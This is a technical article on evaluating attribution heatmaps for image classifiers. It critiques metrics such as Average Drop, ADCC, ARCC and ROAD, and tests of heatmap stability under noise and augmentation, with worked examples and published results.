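The denominator should be the score of the intact image, but some papers print a different formula. The one in Domeniconi and colleagues divides by the score of the masked image, and *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) has no denominator. For map 1, the first version gives 48% and the second gives 0.31. Dividing by the masked score also allows drops above 100%. A map that hides the whole image would get 0.90/0.05, or 1,800%.

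Increase in Confidence, also called Average Increase, is the percentage of images whose score rises when the map is used as a mask. The score can rise when the mask hides evidence for another class, such as a cat next to the dog being explained. It can't rise in the four-region example, where every region adds to the score.

Average Drop in Deletion is the opposite test. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, multiply the image by one minus the map, which hides the salient parts, so a larger drop in the score is better. *Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification* (2022) also treats a larger drop as better but counts a rise in the score as zero, whereas Jung and Oh count it as a negative drop. A review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), states that lower is better,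 which contradicts the original definition.

In the four-region example, the scores of the two masked images always add up to 1, like the deletion and insertion areas, so the second test adds no information. On real networks, the two tests can disagree. Jung and Oh tested a VGG16 on 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes from PASCAL VOC. Grad-CAM++ had a much lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM (17.20% against 30.73%), which is better, but Grad-CAM did slightly better on Average Drop in Deletion, where higher is better (17.43% against 15.85% for Grad-CAM++).

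### Why showing more of the image helps

Average Drop ranks the three informative maps sensibly, with the true contributions first and map 2 last, because the true map shows the most of the image and map 2 the least. Raising any value in any of these maps would improve that map's score, and the map of all ones, which contains no information, scores better than all three.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, used a map they called Fake-CAM to demonstrate the problem. The map is 1 everywhere except the top-left pixel, which is 0. They tested it on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. On a ResNet-50, its Average Drop was 0.38%, compared with 8.61% for Score-CAM and 32.99% for Grad-CAM. Fake-CAM beat every real method on Average Drop on all six networks, and on Average Increase on four of them.

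A mask that blacks out only a corner pixel had an Average Increase of 47.54% on the ResNet-50, against 46.00% for Score-CAM. Such a mask changes the class score slightly and is about as likely to raise it as to lower it. Average Increase counts the rises and ignores their size, so almost any harmless alteration should score near 50%. Score-CAM's 46% is therefore weak evidence that it found the right pixels.

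One remedy is to limit how much of the image a map can leave visible. Wang and colleagues blacked out half of the pixels before computing the drop, and *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) keeps only the most salient 15%. If only the two highest-ranked regions of the example stay visible, map 1 has a drop of 34%. The map of all ones now has a drop of 47% on average, because its four regions are tied and the software picks two of them arbitrarily.

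Limiting a mask's area doesn't remove the advantage of high values within that area. Setting all the remaining values to 1 removes it and makes the test a single point on an insertion curve. Average Drop is such a point only when the mask is made of zeros and ones, though *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* describes it that way in general. Ordinary heatmaps also dim pixels, which an insertion test never does.

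Jung and Oh acknowledge that all three scores favour maps with large values. In their tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, Score-CAM had a lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM (29.91% against 31.89%). But when they used the maps only to rank pixels, Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.4427 against 0.4345) and deletion (0.0891 against 0.1002). Score-CAM's lead on Average Drop therefore probably came from larger map values rather than a better ranking.

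Scores also vary so much with the protocol and the network that they are rarely comparable across papers. Wang and colleagues reported an Average Drop of 31.5% for Score-CAM with half of the image blacked out. Poppi and colleagues, who did not limit how much of the image was blacked out, got values from 5.37% to 26.13% for the same method, depending on the network.

### Adding coherency and complexity

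Poppi and colleagues responded by combining Average Drop with two other measures. One is complexity, the mean value of the map. The other is coherency, which they compute as follows:

1. Make a heatmap for the image.
2. Multiply the image by the heatmap.
3. Make a new heatmap for the masked image with the same method.
4. Correlate the two heatmaps pixel by pixel, and rescale the result from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1.

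The idea is that a good map already contains everything relevant, so removing the rest should not change it. The composite score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of three quantities for which higher is better:

$$\mathrm{ADCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{complexity}}+\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{AD}}\right)^{-1},$$

with Average Drop as a fraction rather than a percentage.

A harmonic mean averages the reciprocals of the components and then inverts the result. Small numbers have large reciprocals, so one low component can greatly reduce the mean. Components of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. Fake-CAM has one dark pixel out of 50,176, so one minus its complexity is about 0.00002. Its ADCC is therefore close to zero, although an ordinary mean of the three components would be about 0.67.

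Real methods came out much closer together. The table gives percentages from the paper for three of the six networks.

| Network | Method | Average Drop | Coherency | Complexity | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 69.20 | 15.65 | 53.52 |
| VGG-16 | Score-CAM | 26.13 | 93.83 | 20.27 | 81.66 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 82.80 | 22.24 | 75.27 |
| ResNet-50 | Score-CAM | 8.61 | 98.12 | 42.05 | 78.14 |
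| ResNeXt-101 | Grad-CAM | 24.12 | 82.94 | 25.45 | 77.62 |
| ResNeXt-101 | Score-CAM | 5.37 | 97.03 | 46.83 | 75.60 |

On VGG-16, Score-CAM lost far less of the class score than Grad-CAM with only slightly larger maps, which counts in its favour. On ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101, its maps had nearly twice the complexity of Grad-CAM's, so part of its small drop must come from showing more of the image. Score-CAM has a better ADCC than Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and a worse one on ResNeXt-101, though the trade-off between the two methods is much the same on both networks.

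Coherency can favour a method that ignores the classifier, because it compares each method only with itself. A method that always marks the centre of the image gets a perfect 1, while one that returned the true contributions in the four-region example would score slightly lower. After masking with (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0), the regions contribute 0.45, 0.125, 0.0375 and 0, which rescale to (1, 0.28, 0.08, 0). The correlation with the first map is 0.97, which gives a coherency of 0.98.

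### Testing metrics with trivial maps

ADCC penalizes a map of ones because the map's complexity is extreme. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore tried a map with moderate values, HalfCAM, which is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Those two pixels keep the rest at 0.5 after rescaling and give the map enough variation to compute a correlation. They also tested a map of random values and a map of ones with a single 0. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks: ResNet18, VGG11, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the transformer Swin-Tiny.

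HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable with those of real CAM methods, probably because a photograph at half brightness is still easy to recognise, so the class score hardly falls. If the two odd pixels stay in the same places, coherency is 1. One minus complexity is 0.5, so with no drop, ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75, about what Grad-CAM scored on the ResNet-50 in the experiment by Poppi and colleagues.

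A darker map might score even higher. If a uniform value of 0.3 reduced the classifier's score by 10%, ADCC would be 0.85, higher than for any real method in their results. The harmonic mean heavily penalises values near zero, but a component of 0.5 or 0.7 lowers it only a little.

Average Drop in Deletion should expose HalfCAM, because inverting a map of 0.5s leaves it unchanged. The classifier would still recognise the object in the image masked by the inverted map, so the drop would be small, which is a bad result on this test. The metric wouldn't expose a map of ones, because its inverse turns the image black, but the complexity metric would.

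Nieradzik and colleagues applied a similar check to tests that remove or restore pixels in order. They compared two trivial maps, random values and the output of an edge detector, with 14 real methods on 15 combinations of dataset and network. Random values should rank last, but they did so in only two of the 15 combinations on deletion, 11 on insertion into a black image and 12 on insertion into a blurred one. Their average deletion score was slightly better than Grad-CAM's (0.302 against 0.310), perhaps because scattered holes disturb a network more than connected ones.

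One paper proposes a metric that changes every pixel by one brightness level out of 255, in the direction that most increases the network's error, then undoes the changes in order of saliency. A saliency map scores better if the class score recovers faster. The metric ranked random saliency values last in all 15 cases.

The metric passes this check but still favors gradient maps. For such a small change $\varepsilon$, undoing it at pixel $i$ raises the class score $f$ by about $\varepsilon\,|\partial f/\partial x_i|$, where $x_i$ is the pixel's value, so the best order ranks pixels by the size of the gradient. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient came first and second on average, with 0.562 and 0.544, compared with 0.477 for Grad-CAM. A trivial-map test can reveal a faulty metric, but passing it doesn't show that a metric ranks real maps correctly.

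### Replacing Average Drop with ROAD

Domeniconi and colleagues kept the structure of ADCC and replaced the Average Drop term with ROAD, which compares the two removal orders after filling the holes from neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{ARCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{complexity}}+\frac{1}{\mathrm{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}.$$

In their experiment, all the trivial maps scored low on both ROAD and ARCC. This makes sense for HalfCAM, because nearly all of its pixels are tied and their order contains no information about the classifier.

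Like the deletion score, ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels. Raising a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8 turns a value of 0.1 into 0.75 and makes the map much broader. In one example, this left ROAD at 0.71 but lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63.

That fall shows that ARCC responds to the values, but not that it responds correctly. The four-region example gives a reason for doubt. Assume a coherency of 0.98 for all three maps:

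| | Map 1 | Map 2 | True contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − Average Drop | 0.674 | 0.595 | 0.697 |
| 1 − complexity | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.563 |
| ROAD | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| ADCC | 0.719 | 0.717 | 0.709 |
| ARCC | 0.601 | 0.624 | 0.588 |

Map 2 has the best ARCC, although it understates region B the most, and the map of true contributions has the worst. In ADCC, map 2's larger drop roughly cancelled its gain in concision, but nothing in ARCC offsets that gain. Only the complexity and coherency terms of ARCC are sensitive to a map's values, and neither compares the size of a value with its effect on the class score. A developer could therefore raise a map's ARCC by exaggerating its peaks, as long as coherency didn't get worse.

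The formula also needs a rule for negative numbers. ROAD is negative when removing the supposedly least relevant pixels degrades the classifier's performance more than removing the most relevant ones. With a coherency of 0.9, a complexity of 0.4 and a ROAD of −0.5, the formula gives 3.86, above the intended maximum of 1. Setting any negative component to zero, and the composite to zero as well, would prevent this. Coherency needs the same rule because Domeniconi and colleagues define it as the correlation without rescaling, so it can also be negative.

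### Comparing metrics with known maps

Domeniconi and colleagues used their artificial images of geometric shapes to find out which metric identifies the best maps. The six classes are filled or empty circles, squares and triangles, placed on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shapes vary randomly in colour, size, angle and position, and the true map marks the shape's pixels.

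They then made heatmaps with ten methods, five of them CAMs, on the same four networks. They measured each map's quality by its cosine similarity to the true map,

$$\mathrm{sim}(L,T)=\frac{L\cdot T}{\lVert L\rVert\,\lVert T\rVert},$$

where $L$ is the heatmap and $T$ the true map, both written as lists of pixel values. Finally, they computed the correlation between this quality and each metric. A metric that is good at recognising accurate maps should have a high correlation.

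FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images with its own score for explanations, served as a second check. The score averages how well the map captures the necessary parts of the bird, how closely the importance it assigns to a part matches the effect of removing that part, and how appropriately the map changes with the class.

ARCC had the highest correlation on the shapes. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD were about equal, given the variation between networks. Average Drop had the lowest correlation on both datasets. This agrees with the results for trivial maps and is a good reason not to rely on Average Drop alone.

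The case for ARCC over ROAD is weaker, because it depends on whether the true maps mark what the networks actually used. The networks' accuracy of about 99% shows that they used the shapes, but not that they used every part of a shape. As Nieradzik and colleagues point out, a single part of an object can be enough to determine its class. For example, a network could recognise a triangle by its corners. A network also has to use the area inside an outline to detect that the shape is empty, even if the true map marks only the outline.

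Suppose a filled triangle covers 100 pixels and the network uses only ten of them, at the corners. If the ground-truth map marks the whole triangle, a faithful map that marks those ten pixels equally has a cosine similarity of 0.32 to it. A blob that covers the triangle and another 100 pixels of background scores 0.71. Cosine similarity would therefore rank the blob higher, and a metric that correctly ranked the faithful map higher would look unreliable by comparison.

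*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, 2021) describes a narrower reference, which counts only the parts that differ between a pair of bird species as true cues. This excludes parts that can't help tell the two species apart, but a network may still use only one of several differences.

Cosine similarity strongly favors concise maps when the shape is small. It ignores a map's overall brightness, so a uniform map of 0.5 scores the same as a map of ones. Both score the square root of the share of the image that the shape covers, which is 0.1 for a shape covering 1% and 0.5 for one covering 25%. The dataset deliberately includes very small shapes. ARCC includes a measure of concision and ROAD doesn't, so some of ARCC's lead on the shapes may come from ARCC and cosine similarity both favoring concise maps. The lead disappears on FunnyBirds, which fits this explanation. But FunnyBirds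 isn't an independent test either, since part of its score comes from removing image content and measuring how the classifier responds, much as ROAD does.

Domeniconi and colleagues took the CAMs from the end of each network's shallowest stage, where maps are detailed and noisy, so the metrics may rank differently on the coarse maps that most people use. The correlations are also imprecise if each is computed from the averages of ten methods, because with ten points an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with true values from about 0 to 0.9. The researchers note that their shapes lack the variety of natural scenes, and they plan to add more kinds of objects and occlusion.

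### What a single number hides

*JAFAR* (2025) introduces a way of enlarging feature maps with guidance from the original image, and uses ADCC to compare the resulting Grad-CAM maps with those of other enlargement methods. Four of them, in percentages:

| Enlargement method | Average Drop | Coherency | Complexity | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPA | 8.5 | 96.5 | 69.6 | 55.4 |
| LiFT | 66.9 | 65.2 | 9.4 | 53.0 |
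| Bilinear interpolation | 19.0 | 88.8 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| JAFAR | 17.4 | 91.4 | 44.1 | 73.3 |

SAPA and LiFT have almost the same ADCC but fail in opposite ways. SAPA's maps preserve the prediction but cover most of the image, while LiFT's are tiny but lose two thirds of the class score. Someone who wants a small, clear mark, or who is checking whether a map includes all the evidence, would need to know how each method fails.

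The paper describes JAFAR's maps as significantly more faithful. JAFAR's ADCC is 11.6 points higher than that of bilinear interpolation, the standard way to enlarge a CAM. But if the bilinear maps had JAFAR's complexity and kept their own drop and coherency, their ADCC would be 72.3. About nine tenths of the gain therefore comes from JAFAR's lower complexity, which isn't evidence of faithfulness.

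The composite score also depends on the order of averaging. The figures in *JAFAR* and in the paper by Poppi and colleagues match the harmonic mean of the column averages. Computing ADCC for each image and then averaging gives a lower result whenever the relative sizes of the three terms in the harmonic mean vary between images. For example, two images might both have perfect coherency and negligible complexity, but one has no drop and the other has a drop of 100%. Their average drop is 50%, which gives an ADCC of 0.75, whereas their separate scores of 1 and 0 average 0.5.

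Readers can check where JAFAR's gain comes from because the paper reports every component. Domeniconi and colleagues report only ARCC for RefineCAM, their method for sharpening CAMs from shallow layers. RefineCAM multiplies a detailed map by the maps from deeper layers, and it raised the average ARCC of Grad-CAM++ on a ResNet18 from 0.37 to 0.51. Because all the multiplied values are between 0 and 1, the new map's values before the final rescaling are never higher than the old map's and are usually much lower. Without separate figures for ROAD and complexity, readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better pixel ranking.

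## Stability when the image is changed

Most of the tests so far, apart from coherency, score a single heatmap. A stability test compares the heatmap of the original image with one made by the same method after the image is changed in a way that should not affect the prediction.

Suppose brightening the four-region image changes map 1 from (1.0, 0.5, 0.1, 0.0) to (0.5, 1.0, 0.1, 0.0). The predicted class stays the same, but the highest-scoring region changes from A to B. If the classifier still relies mainly on A, the second map is wrong.

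*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) uses a simple version of the test on images made from malware. It adds weak noise, with a standard deviation of 5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and recomputes the Grad-CAM map with the same network. The comparison uses 50 randomly chosen images for each method of converting malware to images.

### Changes that should move the map

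Noise and small changes in brightness or hue leave every object where it was, so the heatmap should stay the same. Rotating, shifting or scaling the image moves the object, and the heatmap should move with it. If $E(x)$ is the heatmap of image $x$ and $T$ is the change, the two requirements are

$$E(Tx)=E(x)\quad\text{(invariance)},\qquad E(Tx)=T\,E(x)\quad\text{(equivariance)}.$$

For the second kind of change, the tester has to apply the same change to the first map before comparing the two. Suppose regions A and B form the top row of the image and C and D the bottom row. After a left-to-right flip, a correct map has the values (0.5, 1.0, 0.0, 0.1) in the four positions, but its correlation with map 1 is only 0.58. Flipping map 1 as well raises the correlation to 1.

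Rotations and shifts push part of the image out of the frame and leave empty areas, so the comparison should cover only the parts of the image that both versions show. Rotating a heatmap also requires interpolation, which blurs fine detail and can lower the correlation even for a perfect method. A tester can estimate this loss by rotating a heatmap, rotating it back and correlating the result with the original.

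A coarse map, such as a CAM with a 7 by 7 grid, can look more stable than a gradient map that makes the same error. If a method misplaces a mark by 13 pixels, a square 32 pixels wide still covers 59% of the correct position, while a mark one pixel wide no longer overlaps it at all.

### Comparing two heatmaps

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the values of two maps follow a straight line. Overlap of the top pixels is the share of the highest-ranked pixels that both maps have in common. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the mean, the spread and the pattern of the values within small windows and averages the results. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares two rankings $R$ and $R'$ and gives more weight to the top:

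$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|R_{1:d}\cap R'_{1:d}|}{d}.$$

The fraction is the overlap between the first $d$ places of each ranking, and $p$ is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller $p$ puts more weight on the first places.

The table gives these measures for three changes in map 1. SSIM is calculated with the four regions as one window and without its small stabilising constants. RBO is calculated with $p=0.9$, and the overlap is counted as complete beyond the fourth place.

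| Measure | A and B swapped | C and D swapped | All values halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Overlap of the top region | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Overlap of the top two regions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SSIM | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| RBO | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.56 |

Swapping A and B changes which region mattered most, but the effect on the overlap score depends on how many top regions are compared. The overlap of the top region falls to 0, while the overlap of the top two stays at 1. Intersection over union, which divides the area that two marked regions share by the area they cover together, similarly depends on the threshold. For these two maps, it is 0 at a threshold of 0.6 and 1 at a threshold of 0.4.

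SSIM and distance also change when the whole map gets weaker, unless the tester rescales both maps first. SSIM also overstates the similarity of maps with large empty areas, because its stabilising constants give a perfect score to any window that is empty in both. If four fifths of the windows are empty in both maps and the rest have nothing in common, the average is still 0.80.

### The largest change nearby

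An average over a few alterations can miss a rare but large change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, therefore defined max-sensitivity as the largest change in the map within a distance $r$ of the image:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}=\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\lVert E(y)-E(x)\rVert.$$

A lower max-sensitivity is better. A related measure, the local Lipschitz ratio, divides the change in the map by the size of the change in the image, which max-sensitivity does not do. In the brightening example, the map changes by 0.71, so the ratio would be about 3.5 if the image changed by 0.2. The ratio can grow without limit in a network with ReLU, because the network's gradient can jump between two almost identical images. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the map's values are bounded.

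In practice, software estimates the maximum by trying random images within distance $r$ of the original image. More trials can only raise the estimate, so results from two studies are comparable only if both use the same number of trials, the same $r$ and the same scaling of the maps.

Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant map gets the best possible score on this measure. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, which tested a detector of AI-generated photographs. On 184 images with weak noise, integrated gradients and two Grad-CAM variants had a max-sensitivity of 0.91 to 1.09, while control maps that ignored the detector scored 0.00. Kuturin and colleagues note that the zero doesn't count in the control maps' favor. Max-sensitivity measures distance, so it can't establish their other conclusion, that the noise changed the ranking of the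 pixels almost arbitrarily. Doubling every value in a map moves it by its own length but leaves the ranking unchanged.

Averaging over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, is an easy way to lower sensitivity. Yeh and colleagues tested whether this makes the maps less faithful. Their measure, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the score change predicted from the map when the image is altered and the actual change. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad reduced the max-sensitivity of gradient maps from 1.16 to 0.59 without making them less faithful by this measure, as infidelity went from 0.25 to 0.24.

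The same experiment shows that the two qualities don't always go together. A map that Yeh and colleagues designed to minimise infidelity when square patches are removed had by far the lowest infidelity on ImageNet, 0.04, but also the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as a tension between faithfulness to the classifier at one image and faithfulness averaged over the images around it. A smoothed map describes the classifier's average behaviour on those nearby images, which may differ from its behaviour on the image itself.

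### Everyday alterations of photographs

Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, tested changes that happen in ordinary use. They drew 500 ImageNet photographs at random and kept those that the classifier got right, which left 391 for their main network, a ResNet50. Three of their six augmentations should leave the map alone (brightness, hue and saturation) and three should move it (rotation, scaling and shifting). For each method and augmentation, they proceeded as follows:

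1. Choose a range over which the probability of the class falls by at least 10% on average at one end. For rotation this was 18 degrees either way, and for shifts 6% of the image.
2. Alter each image by evenly spaced amounts within the range and compute a heatmap each time.
3. Correlate each new map with the original one, transformed if necessary, and plot the correlation against the size of the change.
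4. Take the area under this curve as a fraction of the maximum, and divide it by the same area for the class probability.

A score of 1 means the correlation fell as much as the probability did. The table shows four of the eight methods. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative gradients at every ReLU on the way back to the image.

| Method | Brightness | Hue | Rotation | Shift |
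|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.127 | 0.246 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.478 | 0.636 | 0.209 | 0.327 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, most stable version | 0.923 | 1.053 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.005 | 1.028 | 0.819 | 0.875 |

All eight methods were less stable under rotation, scaling and shifting than under changes of colour. The differences between methods were too large to be explained by chance in the choice of images, since the standard errors were at most 0.007. Interpolation and the fine grain of gradient maps may partly explain why the plain gradient scored only 0.127 on rotation, but they can't explain why it scored only 0.468 on brightness, because changing the brightness doesn't move anything in the image.

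Tětková and Hansen conclude that explanations are usually less stable than predictions. This conclusion is less reliable than the ranking of the methods, because it compares a correlation with a probability, and the two have no common scale. A probability can also stay near 1 while the logits change a lot. Dividing by the stability of the prediction probably made little difference, because the ranges were narrow enough to keep the average probability high. Most scores are therefore close to the area under the correlation curve alone.

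Tětková and Hansen found that training with more augmentation made a negligible difference to the stability of the maps. They compared a network trained on a wide range of altered images with one trained only on random crops, flips and erased patches. The comparison didn't include a network trained without augmentation.

Guided backpropagation's high score illustrates the main weakness of stability tests, which is that a map can pass them while depending little on the classifier. When Tětková and Hansen blacked out the most salient pixels, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, a similar technique, did poorly compared with the other methods. They cite earlier work showing that both methods partly reconstruct the image and depend little on the network. A map of an object's edges rotates with the object whatever the classifier does, so an edge detector would pass most of these tests. It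 is therefore a better trivial baseline for them than a constant map. The three versions of relevance propagation did well on both stability and deletion.

Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, repeated the test on images of barley grains, using one small network to detect a fungal infection and another to detect missing husk. As in the closely similar ImageNet results, colour changes disturbed the maps about as little as they disturbed the predictions, and the maps were least stable under rotation, scaling and shifting, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on one dataset. Neither study tested an ordinary CAM, though the barley study included Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by one from guided backpropagation.

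### Six CAM methods under noise

For CAMs, the most direct experiment is by Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*. They argue that a good map should stay the same while the predicted class holds and should change when the class changes. Their metric multiplies two numbers:

- **Consistency.** Software divides the image into segments of similar colour, and the segments are ranked by their average saliency before and after the alteration. Consistency is the median RBO between the two rankings, over images whose predicted class stayed the same.
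- **Responsiveness.** This measures how well the RBO alone separates images whose class changed from those whose class didn't. The unit is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

They tested six CAM methods on four networks, with 1,000 images from each of five datasets. HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with Gaussian noise. The last row is derived from the formula, not measured.

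| Method | Low noise | Medium noise |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.435 | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.390 | 0.374 |
| HiResCAM | 0.365 | 0.344 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.255 | 0.236 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.650 | 0.215 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.230 | 0.210 |
| A map that never moves | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Sarkar and colleagues show example images in which the Eigen-CAM map barely changes even when the noise changes the predicted class, while the Grad-CAM map visibly shifts. This matches the examples Muhammad and Yeasin gave in favour of Eigen-CAM. A test that measures only stability would give Eigen-CAM a better score for keeping nearly the same map when the prediction changes.

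The combined metric multiplies consistency by responsiveness, which was meant to prevent a map that never changes from scoring well, but it doesn't. Such a map has a consistency of 1 and a responsiveness, measured as an AUC, of 0.5. Its score of 0.50 is higher than that of every real method at medium noise. Replacing the AUC with twice the AUC minus 1 would fix this, because guessing would then count as 0. The product can also give the same score to very different methods. Consistency of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.50 gives 0.42, and so does consistency of 0.60 with an AUC of 0.70, but only the second method's maps reflect a change of class better than chance. With the corrected formula, the two methods would score 0 and 0.24.

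Responsiveness can be misleading because noise that changes the class usually disturbs the network more than noise that doesn't, so a map that ignores the class score may still change more in those cases. Consistency requires only that the class stay the same, so an image can count as unchanged even if its class probability drops from 0.95 to 0.40.

Sarkar and colleagues repeated the test with three ways of dividing the image into segments, and the scores changed by only a few thousandths. But they had tuned all three to give the same average number of segments, and that number affects the score. At $p=0.9$, two unrelated rankings have an expected RBO of about 0.10 with 100 segments and about 0.44 with 20. A study that uses larger segments will therefore report more consistent maps unless it subtracts the chance value.

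They preferred RBO to the distance between maps divided by the distance between images, because the ratio sometimes fell when the map had clearly changed more. In one photograph from a set of cats and dogs, a minor change had an RBO of 0.779 and a ratio of 0.289, and a major change had an RBO of 0.502 and a ratio of 0.237. The ratio may fall because the image distance grows faster than the map distance. If the map moves by 0.3 when the image moves by 1, the ratio is 0.3, but if stronger noise moves the map by 0.6 and the image by 3, the ratio is only 0.2. The ratio measures how much the map moves for a given amount of noise, not how much it moves in total.

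There is reason to be cautious about the published scores. The low-strength motion blur used a kernel one pixel wide, which leaves an image unchanged. Every method should therefore have a consistency of 1, but Grad-CAM scored 0.384 and Ablation-CAM 0.228. The scores for medium and high strength are identical to three decimal places for every method and every type of noise. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 also has the same averages as the ordinary one.

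The explanation for Eigen-CAM's low score doesn't fit the formula either. With an AUC of at least 0.5, a score of 0.215 requires a consistency of 0.43 or less, but a map that barely moves would have a higher consistency. The example images are reasonable evidence that Eigen-CAM can ignore a change of class, but the ranking of the six methods needs to be independently replicated.

### A test on simulated mammograms

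In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration treat consistency as the first step in evaluating heatmaps for medical devices. To illustrate it, they applied Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM to 150 simulated mammograms, half of them with a lesion, using a network that locates lesions rather than a plain image classifier. They varied the X-ray dose and image rotation and compared the maps by SSIM, mean squared error and intersection over union. All three measures fluctuated notably while the network's accuracy stayed stable.

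Dose is a good thing to vary, because hospitals use different doses and a lower one makes the image noisier without moving the lesion. One of the rotations was 50 degrees, which is more than a small change in a patient's position. Accuracy was stable over the whole set of images, but the detector's confidence in a particular lesion could still have changed, and the map with it. The test would be stronger if it compared changes in confidence with changes in the map for each image.

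Lago and colleagues also compared the maps with the true positions of the lesions. Ablation-CAM matched these positions much better than Eigen-CAM. The researchers warn that a method can be consistent and still mark the wrong place.

### Training a network to have stable maps

A developer can also make stability part of the training. Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, added a term to the training loss that rewards a network when its Grad-CAM maps move with the image. For image $i$ in a batch, the term is

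$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_iE(x_i),\,E(T_ix_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_iE(x_i),\,E(T_jx_j))/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $T_i$ is a random combination of scaling, cropping and flipping, sim is the cosine similarity of two maps, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.5. The numerator increases with the similarity between the transformed map and the map of the transformed image. Similarity to the maps of other images in the batch increases the denominator and so lowers the ratio.

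The penalty was essential. The table shows the results for a ResNet50 on ImageNet. The last column is the share of the heatmap inside the object's bounding box.

| Training | Accuracy | Heatmap inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 54.77% |
| With the new term | 74.60% | 71.75% |
| Rewarding agreement only | 74.80% | 39.84% |

Without the comparison with other images, the network found the trivial solution and spread its heatmaps across the whole picture.

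The same comparison would be a useful control in a stability test. If every image had the same map, the loss for a batch of 32 would be ln 32, or 3.47, which is the value for guessing. On unseen images in batches of that size, the ordinary ResNet50 had a loss of 3.15 and the newly trained one had a loss of 2.64. With $\tau=0.5$ and maps that contain no negative values, the lowest possible loss is about 1.65, so the training closed roughly a third of the gap between the ordinary network's loss and that minimum. In a stability test, a tester could report how well an image's map agrees with the map of its altered version and, next to it, how well it agrees with the maps of unrelated photographs. Objects in photographs are often near the centre, so the second figure may be well above zero.

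The evidence that the network's reasoning improved is weaker. The insertion score rose from 0.4860 to 0.5216, but the classifier had changed as well as the map. When Pillai and colleagues applied a different heatmap method, contrastive top-down attention, the share of the heatmap inside the box was 74.78% for the ordinary network and 75.50% for the new one, compared with a gain of 17 points for Grad-CAM. They present this as a sign that the improvement generalises. More likely, the ordinary network already used the objects, and the training mostly taught it to produce tidier Grad-CAM maps.

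### The explanation's instability or the classifier's

When a map changes but the predicted class doesn't, the heatmap method may be erratic, or the classifier may have reached the same answer from different evidence. Suppose a network's score is the stronger of two cues, $s=\max(u,v)$, with $u=0.90$ and $v=0.88$. Brightening the image changes them to 0.89 and 0.91. The score rises only from 0.90 to 0.91, but it now depends entirely on the second cue. A faithful gradient map must therefore move from the first cue's location to the second's, which lowers its result on a stability test.

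A short derivation shows how far this can go. Let $P$ be a flip, which only rearranges pixels, and suppose the classifier is perfectly invariant to it, so that $f(Px)=f(x)$ for every image. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives

$$P^{\top}\nabla f(Px)=\nabla f(x),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \nabla f(Px)=P\,\nabla f(x),$$

because undoing a rearrangement is the same as applying its transpose. The gradient map of such a classifier always flips correctly. If it doesn't, the classifier isn't truly invariant, even if its class scores for the two images happen to be equal. For the plain gradient, then, failure on a flip comes from the classifier. Rotation by a few degrees is less clear-cut because of interpolation and the lost corners.

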